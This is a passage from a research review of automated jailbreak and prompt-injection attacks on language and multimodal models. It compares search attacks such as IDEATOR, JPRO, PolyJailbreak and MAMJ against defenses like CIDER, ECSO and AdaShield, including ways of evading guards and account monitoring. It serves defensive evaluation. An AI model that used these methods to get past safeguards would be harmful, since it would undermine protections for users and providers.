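| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

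The static test was most clearly misleading for PIGuard and MELON on Gemini, because the fixed attack never succeeded against them. PIGuard resisted search-based attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defense. Search succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses add no robustness. They expect a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. Results varied widely between runs of the search, so the size of Spotlighting's benefit is uncertain.

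### What people found

The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. The search was also run on 29 scenarios, with up to 800 queries each, and succeeded on 69%, while participants as a group succeeded on all of them.

This comparison favors the humans because many people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

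The share of submissions that succeeded was often higher with a defense than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. This probably doesn't mean Spotlighting made the model weaker, because the competition rewarded short attacks, which gave participants a reason to keep resubmitting shortened versions of one that already worked. MELON was an exception, cutting the share from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. This suggests that MELON made attacks take much more work, though some people still succeeded.

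An earlier study also found that people could beat defenses that had resisted automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model through a chat window. Up to three testers tried each request separately, with 30 minutes per attempt. They succeeded on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests against a defense called CYGNET, while the original CYGNET paper had reported 0% for automated attacks. On the other three defenses, the testers' success rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

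CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defenses, but human testers had more success against CYGNET than against that defense. Defenses may therefore rank differently against human attacks than against automated ones. About 92% of the testers' successful attacks took more than one message, while the automated attacks had only one. Some of the testers' advantage may come from the longer conversation, which an automated search could also use.

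### How much the attacker can spend

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. They tested whether each defense works rather than how hard it is to break, so they don't count a defense as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. An operator could reply that most attackers give up sooner, and that a defense is still useful if it makes an attack take a hundred times more computing power.

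That reply is weaker against the search attack, because successful searches were short. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries without a defense and between 14 and 46 with one. On GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defense and between 38 and 110 with one. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the average number of queries per search. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a later defense, allowed 200 evaluations per case in its own adaptive test, which covers most of that range.

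Reinforcement learning probably takes far more compute, since it also trains the attacking model. GCG also takes a lot of compute, because its original version evaluates the target about 256,000 times to produce one short suffix.

An attack success rate hides these differences. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) explains, a success counts the same whether it takes one query or the entire budget. *TRACE* (2026) therefore divides the average amount spent per request, b, by the success rate:

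cost per success = b / ASR

Suppose an attacker uses an average of 20 queries per request on an undefended model and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success then takes an average of 25 queries. If a defense raises the average to 60 queries per request and cuts the success rate to 30%, the attacker needs an average of 200 queries per success. That is eight times as many, even though the defense still fails on almost a third of requests.

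Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, also think defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources. They measured how much computation three kinds of text attack needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, needed 39 trillion, and randomly chosen templates needed 23 trillion. GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model as on the 0.5-billion one, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. For text, then, considering the attacker's computation strengthens the case for tests without gradients, because the attacks that need the least computation don't use gradients.

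The choice of attack can determine whether a defense appears to help or harm. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 36% of the time and PAIR 98%. After additional safety training, GCG's rate rose to 67% and PAIR's fell to 75%. A tester using only GCG would have concluded that the training had made the model less safe. However, all the attacks were limited to ten steps, which is a severe restriction for GCG because it normally runs for hundreds.

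Testing with too few attempts can also make a system look safer than it is. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports a search that eventually succeeded on every prompt for 40 models. The median prompt took fewer than ten rounds on 31 of them, but the hardest prompt on any model took 926. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a search that succeeded on every request to Qwen3-8B within ten attempts, but needed up to 50 for most of its gains on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Suspending accounts after repeated refusals could therefore meaningfully protect the stronger models. Reporting the success rate at several attempt limits would let operators judge this.

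Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, also estimated the dollar cost of jailbreaking commercial models. They combined known jailbreak techniques at random and looked for combinations that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

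Expert guidance made the search far more productive. On Grok, 385 of 500 expert-guided combinations met the standard, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so they did not test the two models on which no combination succeeded against the kind of adaptive loop that Nasr and colleagues used.

### Combining several defenses

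Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense alone, while a careful operator would use several. They did test one kind of combination by running the outside defenses on the MetaSecAlign model, and search attacks still succeeded between 64% and 99% of the time.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations more systematically, using 19 text jailbreaks and 15 defenses. One attack is labeled "Adaptive" but is static, because it uses a fixed template and suffix from an earlier paper. SequentialBreak hides the request in a series of other prompts. ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword the request and nest it inside another task.

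The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on 200 HarmBench requests. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works, with up to 15 attempts for "Adaptive", 36 for SequentialBreak and 80 for ReNeLLM. The last column gives the percentage of 250 harmless prompts that the system refused.

| Guards | "Adaptive" | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
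| None | 96 | 99.5 | 92 | 0 |
| Two on the input | 0 | 14 | 57 | 1.2 |
| Two on the input, two on the output | 0 | 13 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Two on the input, a safety reminder, three on the output | 0 | 16.5 | 0 | 8.0 |

ReNeLLM succeeded on more than half of the requests despite the two input guards, which a tester who used only the attack labeled "Adaptive" would have thought sufficient. Some of ReNeLLM's advantage comes from making more attempts. On GPT-3.5 with the same two guards, it succeeded on about 26% of requests in an average run and on 57% over four runs.

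The combinations helped because the guards had different weaknesses. On GPT-3.5, ReNeLLM succeeded 57% of the time against the two input guards and 9% against a pair of output guards. SequentialBreak succeeded 10% of the time against the input guards and 55% against the output guards. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 mini with the largest combination.

These are good results against attacks that can't adapt to the guards. Luo and Han selected the attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. None of the attacks used the guards' verdicts to revise its wording, as the search against the filters did. The low rates for the largest combinations therefore don't contradict the 2025 results.

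Combining defenses also helps less if they fail on the same inputs. If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. That share rises to 3.7% if the correlation between their failures is 0.30, and to 7.8% if it is 0.75. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven jailbreak defenses under one adaptive attacker, in which all fifteen measurable pairs had correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. Most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for the difficulty of each case, which suggests that the defenses tended to fail on the same difficult cases.

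### What carries over to images

The same search loop can be used against multimodal models. It needs a way to make new inputs and a way to score the replies, so the inputs can be pictures of text or generated scenes, as in IDEATOR and later multimodal search attacks.

Several image defenses also resemble the language-model defenses that failed. AdaShield adds a safety prompt, as RPO does. VLGuard trains the model on harmful examples. CIDER and JailGuard are detectors whose verdicts an attacker may be able to observe. BlueSuffix and ECSO both depend on a language model recognizing harm, so an attacker could search for wording that gets past it. These similarities are a reason to run the same kind of test on image defenses, but they don't establish that the defenses would fail it.

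These success rates don't carry over to multimodal jailbreak defenses. Sending an email is something models normally do, so a planted instruction to send one doesn't have to overcome training to refuse, as a jailbreak does. The two jailbreak defenses among the twelve also failed, but they were tested on text, against an attacker who could see output probabilities. None of the twelve is a purifier or a captioner.

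The preference for attacks without gradients also carries over only partly to images. GCG has difficulty swapping whole words, a problem that doesn't arise with pixels. Nasr and colleagues describe their automated text attacks as less reliable than the standard gradient attack on images. A tester evaluating a purifier such as DiffPure should therefore keep a gradient-based attack and add a search over visible content. Caption conversion is closer to the text setting, but the attacker still has to find a picture that produces a useful caption.

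*VLMShield* (2026), a detector for harmful image and text inputs, shows how a newer defense can come with adaptive tests that still leave a gap. The image attack in those tests minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) · L_adv + λ · L_evade

L_adv rewards a harmful answer, L_evade rewards getting past the detector, and λ balances the two. The text attack uses GCG, and a third attack hides a small amount of harmful text in a long harmless passage. The first two attacks adapt to the detector through gradients, and the third exploits how the detector splits text into chunks. A search that revises the words or objects in a picture after each refusal would test a method that these three don't cover.

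## IDEATOR and later multimodal search attacks

Several teams have automated the kind of search that VLMShield's tests leave out. An attacking model describes a picture and writes a message to go with it, an image generator draws the picture, and the target model replies. The attacking model then uses the reply to revise the description and the message. Nasr and colleagues used the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating on text.

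### Why the defense's derivatives don't matter

Suppose a defense D processes the image v and the text x before the target model F replies. A gradient-based attack needs the derivative of F(D(v, x)) with respect to the pixels, which is a problem if D turns the picture into words. A search needs only the reply y. The attacking model A uses it to propose the next input:

y = F(D(v, x)), then (v′, x′) = A(v, x, y)

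Neither step uses a derivative of D or F. Suppose D replaces each picture with a caption, and the attacker wants a pancake recipe. The attacker sends a photograph of flour, eggs, milk and a frying pan and asks what to cook. The attacker never sees the caption, but if the reply is an omelet recipe, the attacker can infer that the caption may have left out the flour and make the bag of flour larger in the next picture.

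A defense can stop this search by recognizing and blocking the content, or it can slow the search down. If every refusal is the same, the attacker can't tell which attempt came closest, and if the defense is random, an input that works once may fail the next time. Differentiable and non-differentiable defenses can both create these obstacles.

The simplest search attack uses the target model's reply only to decide when to stop. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes one that tries many random variations of a request. It succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4o with image inputs. On text, it used up to 10,000 variations per request. The attacks below use a model to design each input and send at most a few dozen queries per request.

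### IDEATOR: seven lines of attack, three rounds each

*IDEATOR* (Ruofan Wang et al., ICCV 2025) uses MiniGPT-4 as the attacking model and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as the image generator. After each reply from the target, MiniGPT-4 analyzes what went wrong, then writes a new image description and a new message. The target receives only the latest input. With 7 separate lines of attack (breadth) and 3 rounds in each (depth), a request gets up to 21 queries.

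IDEATOR's main target was also MiniGPT-4. The researchers took 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and judged the answers by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was relevant and actionable. IDEATOR succeeded on 94% of them, with an average of 5.34 queries per success. The model complied with 35% of the requests without any attack. Qi and colleagues' universal image reached 68%, and the best gradient-based attack, which tunes an image and a text together, also reached 94%.

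The next table shows how IDEATOR's success rate, in percent, depended on breadth and depth.

| Rounds in each line | 1 line | 3 lines | 5 lines | 7 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |

Much of IDEATOR's success came from repeated attempts, since a single attempt worked only 45% of the time. Revising an attempt helped little more than starting over. Three fresh attempts succeeded on 64% of requests, and one attempt revised twice succeeded on 68%. Seven fresh attempts did better than three attempts each revised twice, even though the revised attempts used nine queries in total.

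The picture and the text were about equally useful. The pictures alone succeeded on 85% of requests and the texts alone on 86%.

Ruofan Wang and colleagues also sent the finished inputs to three other models. The success rate was 82% on a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-Chat, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Meta's Chameleon, compared with 7% to 16% for the plain requests. The main experiments included no defense that processes the input.

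### JPRO: four cooperating agents

*JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work among four agents. A planner chooses tactics, and an attacker writes the image description and the message. A modifier corrects pictures that don't match the plan. A verifier scores each reply for harm and relevance and suggests changes. GPT-4.1 serves as planner and attacker, and GPT-4o as verifier. Each request gets five plans, each tried in a conversation of up to seven turns.

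The table gives success rates on RedTeam-2K, in percent, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| FigStep | 13.9 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 44.9 |
| Visual-RolePlay | 23.2 | 19.8 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| IDEATOR | 51.4 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 60.9 |
| JPRO | 61.0 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 75.5 |

Both searches did much better than FigStep and Visual-RolePlay, but JPRO's lead over IDEATOR may come from having more attempts per request. JPRO allows 35 turns, while IDEATOR's original setting allows 21 queries. When Zhou and colleagues limited JPRO to 20 or 21 turns, it succeeded on only 38% to 43% of requests on GPT-4o. If they ran IDEATOR at its original setting, JPRO was the weaker attack when both had about the same number of attempts.

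Depth mattered more on GPT-4o than on MiniGPT-4. One plan with seven turns succeeded on 22.5% of requests, compared with 14.8% for seven plans with one turn each. Some of that gain may come from the longer conversation rather than from better revisions. Without the verifier's guidance, JPRO still had a success rate of 50.4%, down from 61.7%.

Zhou and colleagues also built a defense against their own attack, JPRO, by telling GPT-4o to refuse any input that used one of four JPRO tactics, such as role-play or metaphor. On HarmBench requests, JPRO's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 65.5% to 27.5%, and it fell by more than half on the other three models. They attribute the remaining successes to JPRO's ability to combine tactics, but only about 30% of the successful attacks combined them. A filter that refuses role-play and metaphor would also block a lot of harmless writing, and they didn't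 measure how much.

### PolyJailbreak: learning which disguises to combine

*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from IDEATOR's, gives the attacker a library of reusable techniques. Some disguise the text, some create or alter the picture, and some add persuasion. A small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses a combination, GPT-3.5 writes the input, and the image generator FLUX draws the picture. DeepSeek-V3 judges each reply, and the search stops after a success or 15 steps.

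The table compares PolyJailbreak's success rates, in percent, with those of FigStep and FlipAttack on 400 harmful requests. FlipAttack is a fixed disguise that uses only text.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| FlipAttack | 90.8 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 46.0 |
| PolyJailbreak's text alone | 71.0 | 65.8 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
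| Original request with PolyJailbreak's image | 9.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| PolyJailbreak | 97.5 | 86.0 | 97.3 | 34.5 |

FlipAttack, which uses neither images nor search, beat PolyJailbreak on GPT-4.1 and Claude, so a multimodal search is not always the strongest test of a multimodal model. On Gemini, PolyJailbreak needed both its text and its image, since each alone succeeded on about a quarter of requests. But the search had tuned the text and image to work together, so a search for the best text alone might have done better than the result in the third row.

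Xinkai Wang and colleagues also tested PolyJailbreak against three defenses: AdaShield's safety prompt, ECSO's self-check and caption, and SmoothLLM, which answers several randomly altered copies of the typed prompt and follows the majority. They don't say whether they reran the search with each defense in place, so the results can't be treated as adaptive tests.

The missing detail matters especially for ECSO. If ECSO was running during the search, the attacker saw only the answers ECSO let through and could learn which wording passes the self-check. If the researchers added ECSO afterward, the search selected inputs only for their effect on the undefended model. In either case, a high success rate would show that ECSO is weak, but a low one would be good evidence for ECSO only if it ran during the search.

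### MAMJ: training the attacker

IDEATOR starts from scratch on each new request. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) instead trained the attacking model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, on 1,072 practice requests, with GPT-4o as the target. They call the method MAMJ.

Training has two stages. In the first, another language model examines failed attacks and rewrites the attacker's general instructions, keeping a new version only if it works better. In the second, the instructions stay fixed and reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights. The attacker makes four attempts at each request, and each attempt's reward r becomes an advantage:

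advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If three attempts score 0 and one scores 1, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes attacks like the successful one more likely. If all four fail equally, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The first stage avoids this problem because a written critique can be useful even when every attempt fails. This kind of training needs no gradients from the target, so a captioner in front of GPT-4o wouldn't prevent it.

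The trained attack takes two rounds on each new request. Cui and colleagues tested it on the 1,680 requests of MM-SafetyBench, with GPT-4o as judge. VisCo is another attack that uses feedback to revise its inputs, and Seed 2.0 is a ByteDance model. The success rates are percentages.

| Attack | Rounds | GPT-4o | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Seed 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 1 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 22.5 |
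| VisCo | 4 | 54.2 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| IDEATOR | 3 | 61.9 | 56.7 | 62.9 |
| MAMJ | 2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 83.0 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for MAMJ (81.0%, 78.9% and 82.3%). FigStep's results for GPT-4o and Gemini are identical on all 13 topics, which is probably a copying error.

The attacker had never trained on Gemini or Seed, so what it learned carries over to other models. Without training, the same attacker succeeded on 35.4% of requests to GPT-4o. Better instructions alone raised this to 68.7%, and reinforcement learning alone to 63.2%.

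MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR is less impressive for two reasons. First, IDEATOR had only three queries per request here, a seventh of the number it originally had. On MiniGPT-4, reducing IDEATOR from seven lines of attack to one had lowered its success rate from 94% to 68%. Second, more than half of MAMJ's lead on GPT-4o comes from the five topics on advice and politics, where many people wouldn't consider an answer harmful. On the eight topics that Gou and colleagues used to test ECSO, going by the topic scores, MAMJ succeeds 88% of the time and IDEATOR 73%.

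MAMJ's advantage also shrank when GPT-4o had a defense. VLMGuard-R1, like AdaShield, adds safety instructions to the prompt, while Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard filter the answer.

| Defense on GPT-4o | IDEATOR | MAMJ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| AdaShield | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.1% | 54.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 49.6% | 64.2% |

MAMJ lost a larger share of its successes than IDEATOR under all four of these defenses, although Cui and colleagues describe it as relatively stable. With AdaShield, MAMJ succeeded on 53% of requests and IDEATOR on 54% across the same eight topics. MAMJ had trained against GPT-4o without a defense, so some of what it learned may not have applied. Retraining it against the defenses, which Cui and colleagues didn't do, might recover much of the loss.

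### Searching through a defense or transferring finished attacks

A tester can combine a search with a defense in two ways. Let s be the judge's score for a reply and u the complete input, picture and text.

- Search through the defense: look for the u that maximizes s(F(D(u))).
- Transfer a finished attack: look for the u that maximizes s(F(u)), then measure s(F(D(u))).

A search attack tests a defense adaptively only if the search runs against the defended system. An attack developed on a different system and then transferred is a static test, however many times it was revised, because the attacker never saw how the defended system responds.

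JPRO's results suggest how much this can matter, although they involve a change of model rather than an added defense. When JPRO searched directly against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 61% of RedTeam-2K requests. Attacks found by searching against Gemini, Qwen and InternVL succeeded on only 41% to 44% when transferred to GPT-4o. A tester who used only the transferred attacks would have missed about a third of the successes.

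A successful attack can fail when replayed, even on the same model. Ruofan Wang and colleagues built the VLJailbreakBench benchmark from attacks that had worked in earlier searches. For its harder part, they used Gemini models to attack GPT-4o mini and kept up to three successful inputs per request. When they reran those inputs, GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to only 72.2% of them. Random variation, an updated model or a different judge could explain the drop. A tester who replays stored attacks on a defended model should therefore also replay them without the defense, to avoid attributing failures to the defense that it didn't cause.

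The four systems differ in what they use as feedback and in how they handled defenses.

| System | Queries per request | Feedback | Judge of the results | Defense during the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEATOR | Up to 21 | Last picture and reply | People | No input defense tested |
| JPRO | 5 conversations of up to 7 turns | Replies, scores and advice | GPT-4o | Apparently, for its tactic filter |
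| PolyJailbreak | Up to 15 | Replies, harm scores and refusals | Safety classifier | Not stated |
| MAMJ | 2, after about 8,800 in training | Replies, plus scores in training | GPT-4o | During the two rounds, but not in training |

MAMJ falls between the two kinds of test. Cui and colleagues ran the two rounds with each defense active, so the attacker could react to replies shaped by AdaShield or VLMGuard-R1. Whether it could react to the answer filters is uncertain, because the paper describes them as a check on the target's reply and doesn't make clear whether the attacker learned that a filter had blocked the reply. For all four defenses, the attacker's instructions and weights came from training without that defense.

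ECSO is the only defense in these tests that replaces the image with text, and PolyJailbreak's results are inconclusive on whether a search can bypass it. None of the four papers tests a diffusion purifier such as DiffPure. The argument for using search against either kind of defense is therefore based on how the search loop works and on results against other defenses.

### Query limits and account monitoring

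Larger budgets also help multimodal searches. *SceneJail* (2026), a search attack that uses video, allows 25 queries per request. Trying two scenarios instead of one raised its success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, but adding more scenarios generally helped less. An eighth turn improved JPRO's success rate by less than one percentage point.

A plateau like this may reflect the attacker's limits rather than the target's. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that, with unlimited planning, JPRO's maximum success rate equals the target's true vulnerability. But the proof assumes that JPRO can generate every effective attack, which is what is in doubt. Improving the attacker's instructions alone nearly doubled MAMJ's untrained success rate.

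Forecasting beyond the tested budget is also risky. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* assumed that success rates follow a power law and predicted the rates at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the rates don't follow a clean power law.

A provider can suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, so real attackers may not get to use their full query budget. This gives transferred attacks some value in testing, because an attacker who fears suspension can search on an open model and send only the finished input to the defended system. JPRO's inputs developed on Qwen and InternVL worked on GPT-4o more than 40% of the time. MAMJ needed about 8,800 queries to GPT-4o in training, but the providers of Gemini and Seed would have seen only two queries per request. Monitoring may therefore stop a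 long search on the defended system without stopping attacks prepared elsewhere.

### Judges and attacking models

A search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The best judge in Mu's comparison had an error rate of 3.9%. Even at that rate, 15 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 45% of the time if the errors were independent. The problem gets worse if the attacker learns what the judge scores highly, since it can then look for answers that score well but aren't useful.

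IDEATOR's human review addresses this best. JPRO is more exposed because GPT-4o both guides the search and scores the results. MAMJ also trained on GPT-4o's scores, but Cui and colleagues had Seed 2.0 score the same answers again. The success rate on GPT-4o barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.1%, so MAMJ probably didn't just exploit a quirk in GPT-4o's scoring. However, both judges followed the same rules, which count some legal and medical advice as violations, so they could make the same errors.

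The attacking model also has to comply with requests to write attacks. Ruofan Wang and colleagues chose a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Vicuna because Llama models often refuse such requests, and they acknowledge a trade-off between weak safety training and strong abilities. Zhou and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 partly for its low refusal rate. With GPT-4.1 as the attacker, JPRO succeeded on 74.5% of HarmBench requests against InternVL2.5. The rate was 65.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused more often, and 58.5% with an open Qwen model that was weaker at handling images.

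A defense can therefore look strong because the attacking model refused to attack it or attacked it poorly. To check for this, a tester can report how often the attacking model refused and run the same search, with the same budget, on the target without the defense.

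## OmniSafeBench-MM: thirteen defenses under several attacks

Papers on search attacks usually test a few defenses each, and rarely the same ones. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) is a benchmark that ran thirteen defenses against the same four attacks. It tested CIDER and AdaShield on the same inputs, which MMJ-Bench never did.

### Attacks, requests and scoring

The benchmark ran thirteen attacks from five families.

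| Family | What the attack does | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Image optimization | Tunes pixels with gradients | Visual-Adv, ImgJP, DeltaJP |
| Joint optimization | Tunes the image and the text | UMK, JPS |
| Visual carriers | Puts the request in the image as words or pictures | FigStep, QR-Attack, Hades |
| Unusual inputs | Shuffles, blends or crowds the input | CS-DJ, SI-Attack, JOOD |
| Hidden requests | Splits or encodes the request | HIMRD, MML |

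Visual-Adv is Qi and colleagues' universal image, and QR-Attack comes from MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4o wrote most of the harmful requests, which cover 50 categories. The rates in the defense tests are all consistent with a set of 1,500 requests.

A judge scores each answer for harm (1 to 10), how well it fulfills the request (1 to 5) and detail (1 to 5). An attack succeeds only if the answer scores at least 3 on all three scales. If pancake recipes were forbidden, an answer that said only to mix a batter and fry it would probably fail on detail. The standard is stricter than in many other studies, so the success rates look low compared with theirs.

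OmniSafeBench-MM tested the five gradient-based attacks only on an undefended MiniGPT-4, where they succeeded between 15.4% and 62.9% of the time. Jia and colleagues don't report a success rate for an ordinary image. In MMJ-Bench, a 13B MiniGPT-4 complied with 73.5% of requests when given a blank image, so it is unclear how much these attacks added.

### Scores without a defense

The table gives success rates in percent for the four attacks that the benchmark later ran against defenses.

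| Attack | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.1V | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 4.20 | 9.67 | 15.80 | 4.20 | 51.27 | 44.53 |
| MML | 15.27 | 56.60 | 50.67 | 7.53 | 22.67 | 0.33 |
| CS-DJ | 9.73 | 23.00 | 32.00 | 14.27 | 30.93 | 25.60 |
| HIMRD | 5.13 | 12.87 | 30.60 | 0.53 | 43.07 | 24.53 |

A tester who tried only FigStep on GPT-4o would have reported a success rate below 10%, while MML succeeded almost six times as often. But CS-DJ did better than MML on Claude, and FigStep did better than MML on GLM-4.1V, so none of these attacks can represent semantic attacks in general.

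DeepSeek-VL2 probably scored 0.33% on MML because it couldn't decode the input, rather than because of good safety training. Its answers averaged only 1.19 out of 5 for fulfilling the request, while Claude, which also rarely gave harmful answers to MML, averaged 2.27.

That explanation is unlikely for GPT-5, which is more capable than GPT-4o. MML's success rate fell from 56.60% on GPT-4o to 15.27% on GPT-5, most likely because of better safety training, although filters around the commercial models may also have contributed.

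Newer results show the same wide spread between models. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of wording them, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction. The average attack success rate was 2.17% on GPT-5, 8.96% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.50% on Gemini 3 Flash and 78.38% on GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score. Size doesn't explain the spread, since the rate was 19.84% on the small Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.02% on Qwen3-VL-Plus.

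The wording had the largest effect in that study, with success rates differing by more than 40 percentage points between the strongest and weakest versions. Instructions written in the image succeeded less often than typed ones (40.59% against 50.70%), and misreadings explained only a small part of the difference. Compared with using no image, a picture of an authorization document raised the success rate by 13 points, and a blank image raised it by 2.

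Such scores can change with the next release. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the following point release. The success rate of one-shot persuasion, the kind of attack that needed the fewest resources in the study, rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on the point release.

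### CIDER, ECSO, JailGuard and AdaShield

Jia and colleagues compared the thirteen defenses on two open models and one commercial model. They charted the combined results and gave exact rates for GPT-4o. The percentages below are GPT-4o success rates for the four defenses discussed earlier, including the static version of AdaShield.

| Attack | No defense | CIDER | ECSO | JailGuard | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
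| CS-DJ | 23.00 | 3.20 | 13.20 | 3.13 | 9.07 |
| FigStep | 9.67 | 9.20 | 8.27 | 9.13 | 1.27 |
| MML | 56.60 | 55.47 | 27.47 | 56.13 | 37.93 |
| HIMRD | 12.87 | 10.13 | 5.67 | 10.07 | 1.40 |

A defense built for one family of attacks often did much less against another. AdaShield, designed for requests placed in images, stopped 87% of the FigStep attacks that succeeded without a defense, but only a third of such MML attacks. CIDER, designed for pixel perturbations, stopped 5% for FigStep and 2% for MML. MMJ-Bench has no result for CIDER against FigStep, and this one fills that gap, though on a different model. It agrees with the prediction that readable text should get past the detector.

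CIDER's result on CS-DJ doesn't fit this pattern. CS-DJ surrounds written sub-questions with unrelated pictures, and CIDER cut its success rate by 86%. Denoising may change a crowded collage enough to cross the threshold, in which case CIDER would probably refuse harmless collages too.

JailGuard's scores are also strangely close to CIDER's. On three of the four attacks, they differ by about one request in 1,500, even though CIDER denoises the image and JailGuard compares replies to altered copies. This may be a coincidence, but someone should rerun both.

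ECSO halved MML's success rate but barely affected FigStep's. Gou and colleagues had found ECSO very effective against images of text on LLaVA, so the FigStep result is disappointing, but it matches ECSO's weak performance on Qwen3-VL-8B. Neither test's results include how often the self-check flagged answers.

The other nine defenses were just as uneven across attacks. UniGuard, which Jia and colleagues class as purification, cut CS-DJ's success rate to 3.53% but left MML's at 49.53%. Llama Guard 4 cut HIMRD's rate from 12.87% to 1.27% but left MML's at 55.67%. With QGuard, only 0.13% of MML attacks succeeded, compared with 18.67% of CS-DJ attacks.

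Filters that check the model's answer don't need to decode an MML input, but their results varied widely. MML's success rate was 0.27% against MLLM-Protector, 19.93% against Llama Guard 3 and 56.27% against ShieldLM.

On LLaVA-1.5, the benchmark tested two more defenses, which change the model or how it generates text. VLGuard's training cut FigStep's success rate from 15.47% to zero and HIMRD's from 20.20% to 1.20%. MML's rate rose from 0.67% to 1.13%, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that the training may have created a new weakness. With 1,500 requests, that is a rise from 10 successes to 17, which could be chance.

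The defense tests include no gradient-based attacks. CIDER's scores here can't be combined into one complete test with MMJ-Bench's scores on optimized images, because the models and judges differ.

### Why a broad table is still a static test

Jia and colleagues don't describe adapting the attacks to the defenses. HIMRD revises its inputs over several rounds, but the paper doesn't say whether it did so against each defended system. The rates therefore show how well each defense handles inputs that weren't designed to defeat it. For example, AdaShield's 1.27% on FigStep doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who rewords the request after each refusal.

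Adding more fixed attacks helps when one of them suits the defense, as MML suited CIDER, but it can't replace a search. Results from Cui and colleagues give an idea of the gap. On the same 1,680 requests, four fixed attacks on Seed 2.0 had success rates of 9.46%, 10.12%, 9.58% and 22.50%. Even if no two attacks had broken the same request, together they would have broken only 51.66%. IDEATOR broke 62.92% with three rounds per request, compared with four for the fixed attacks combined.

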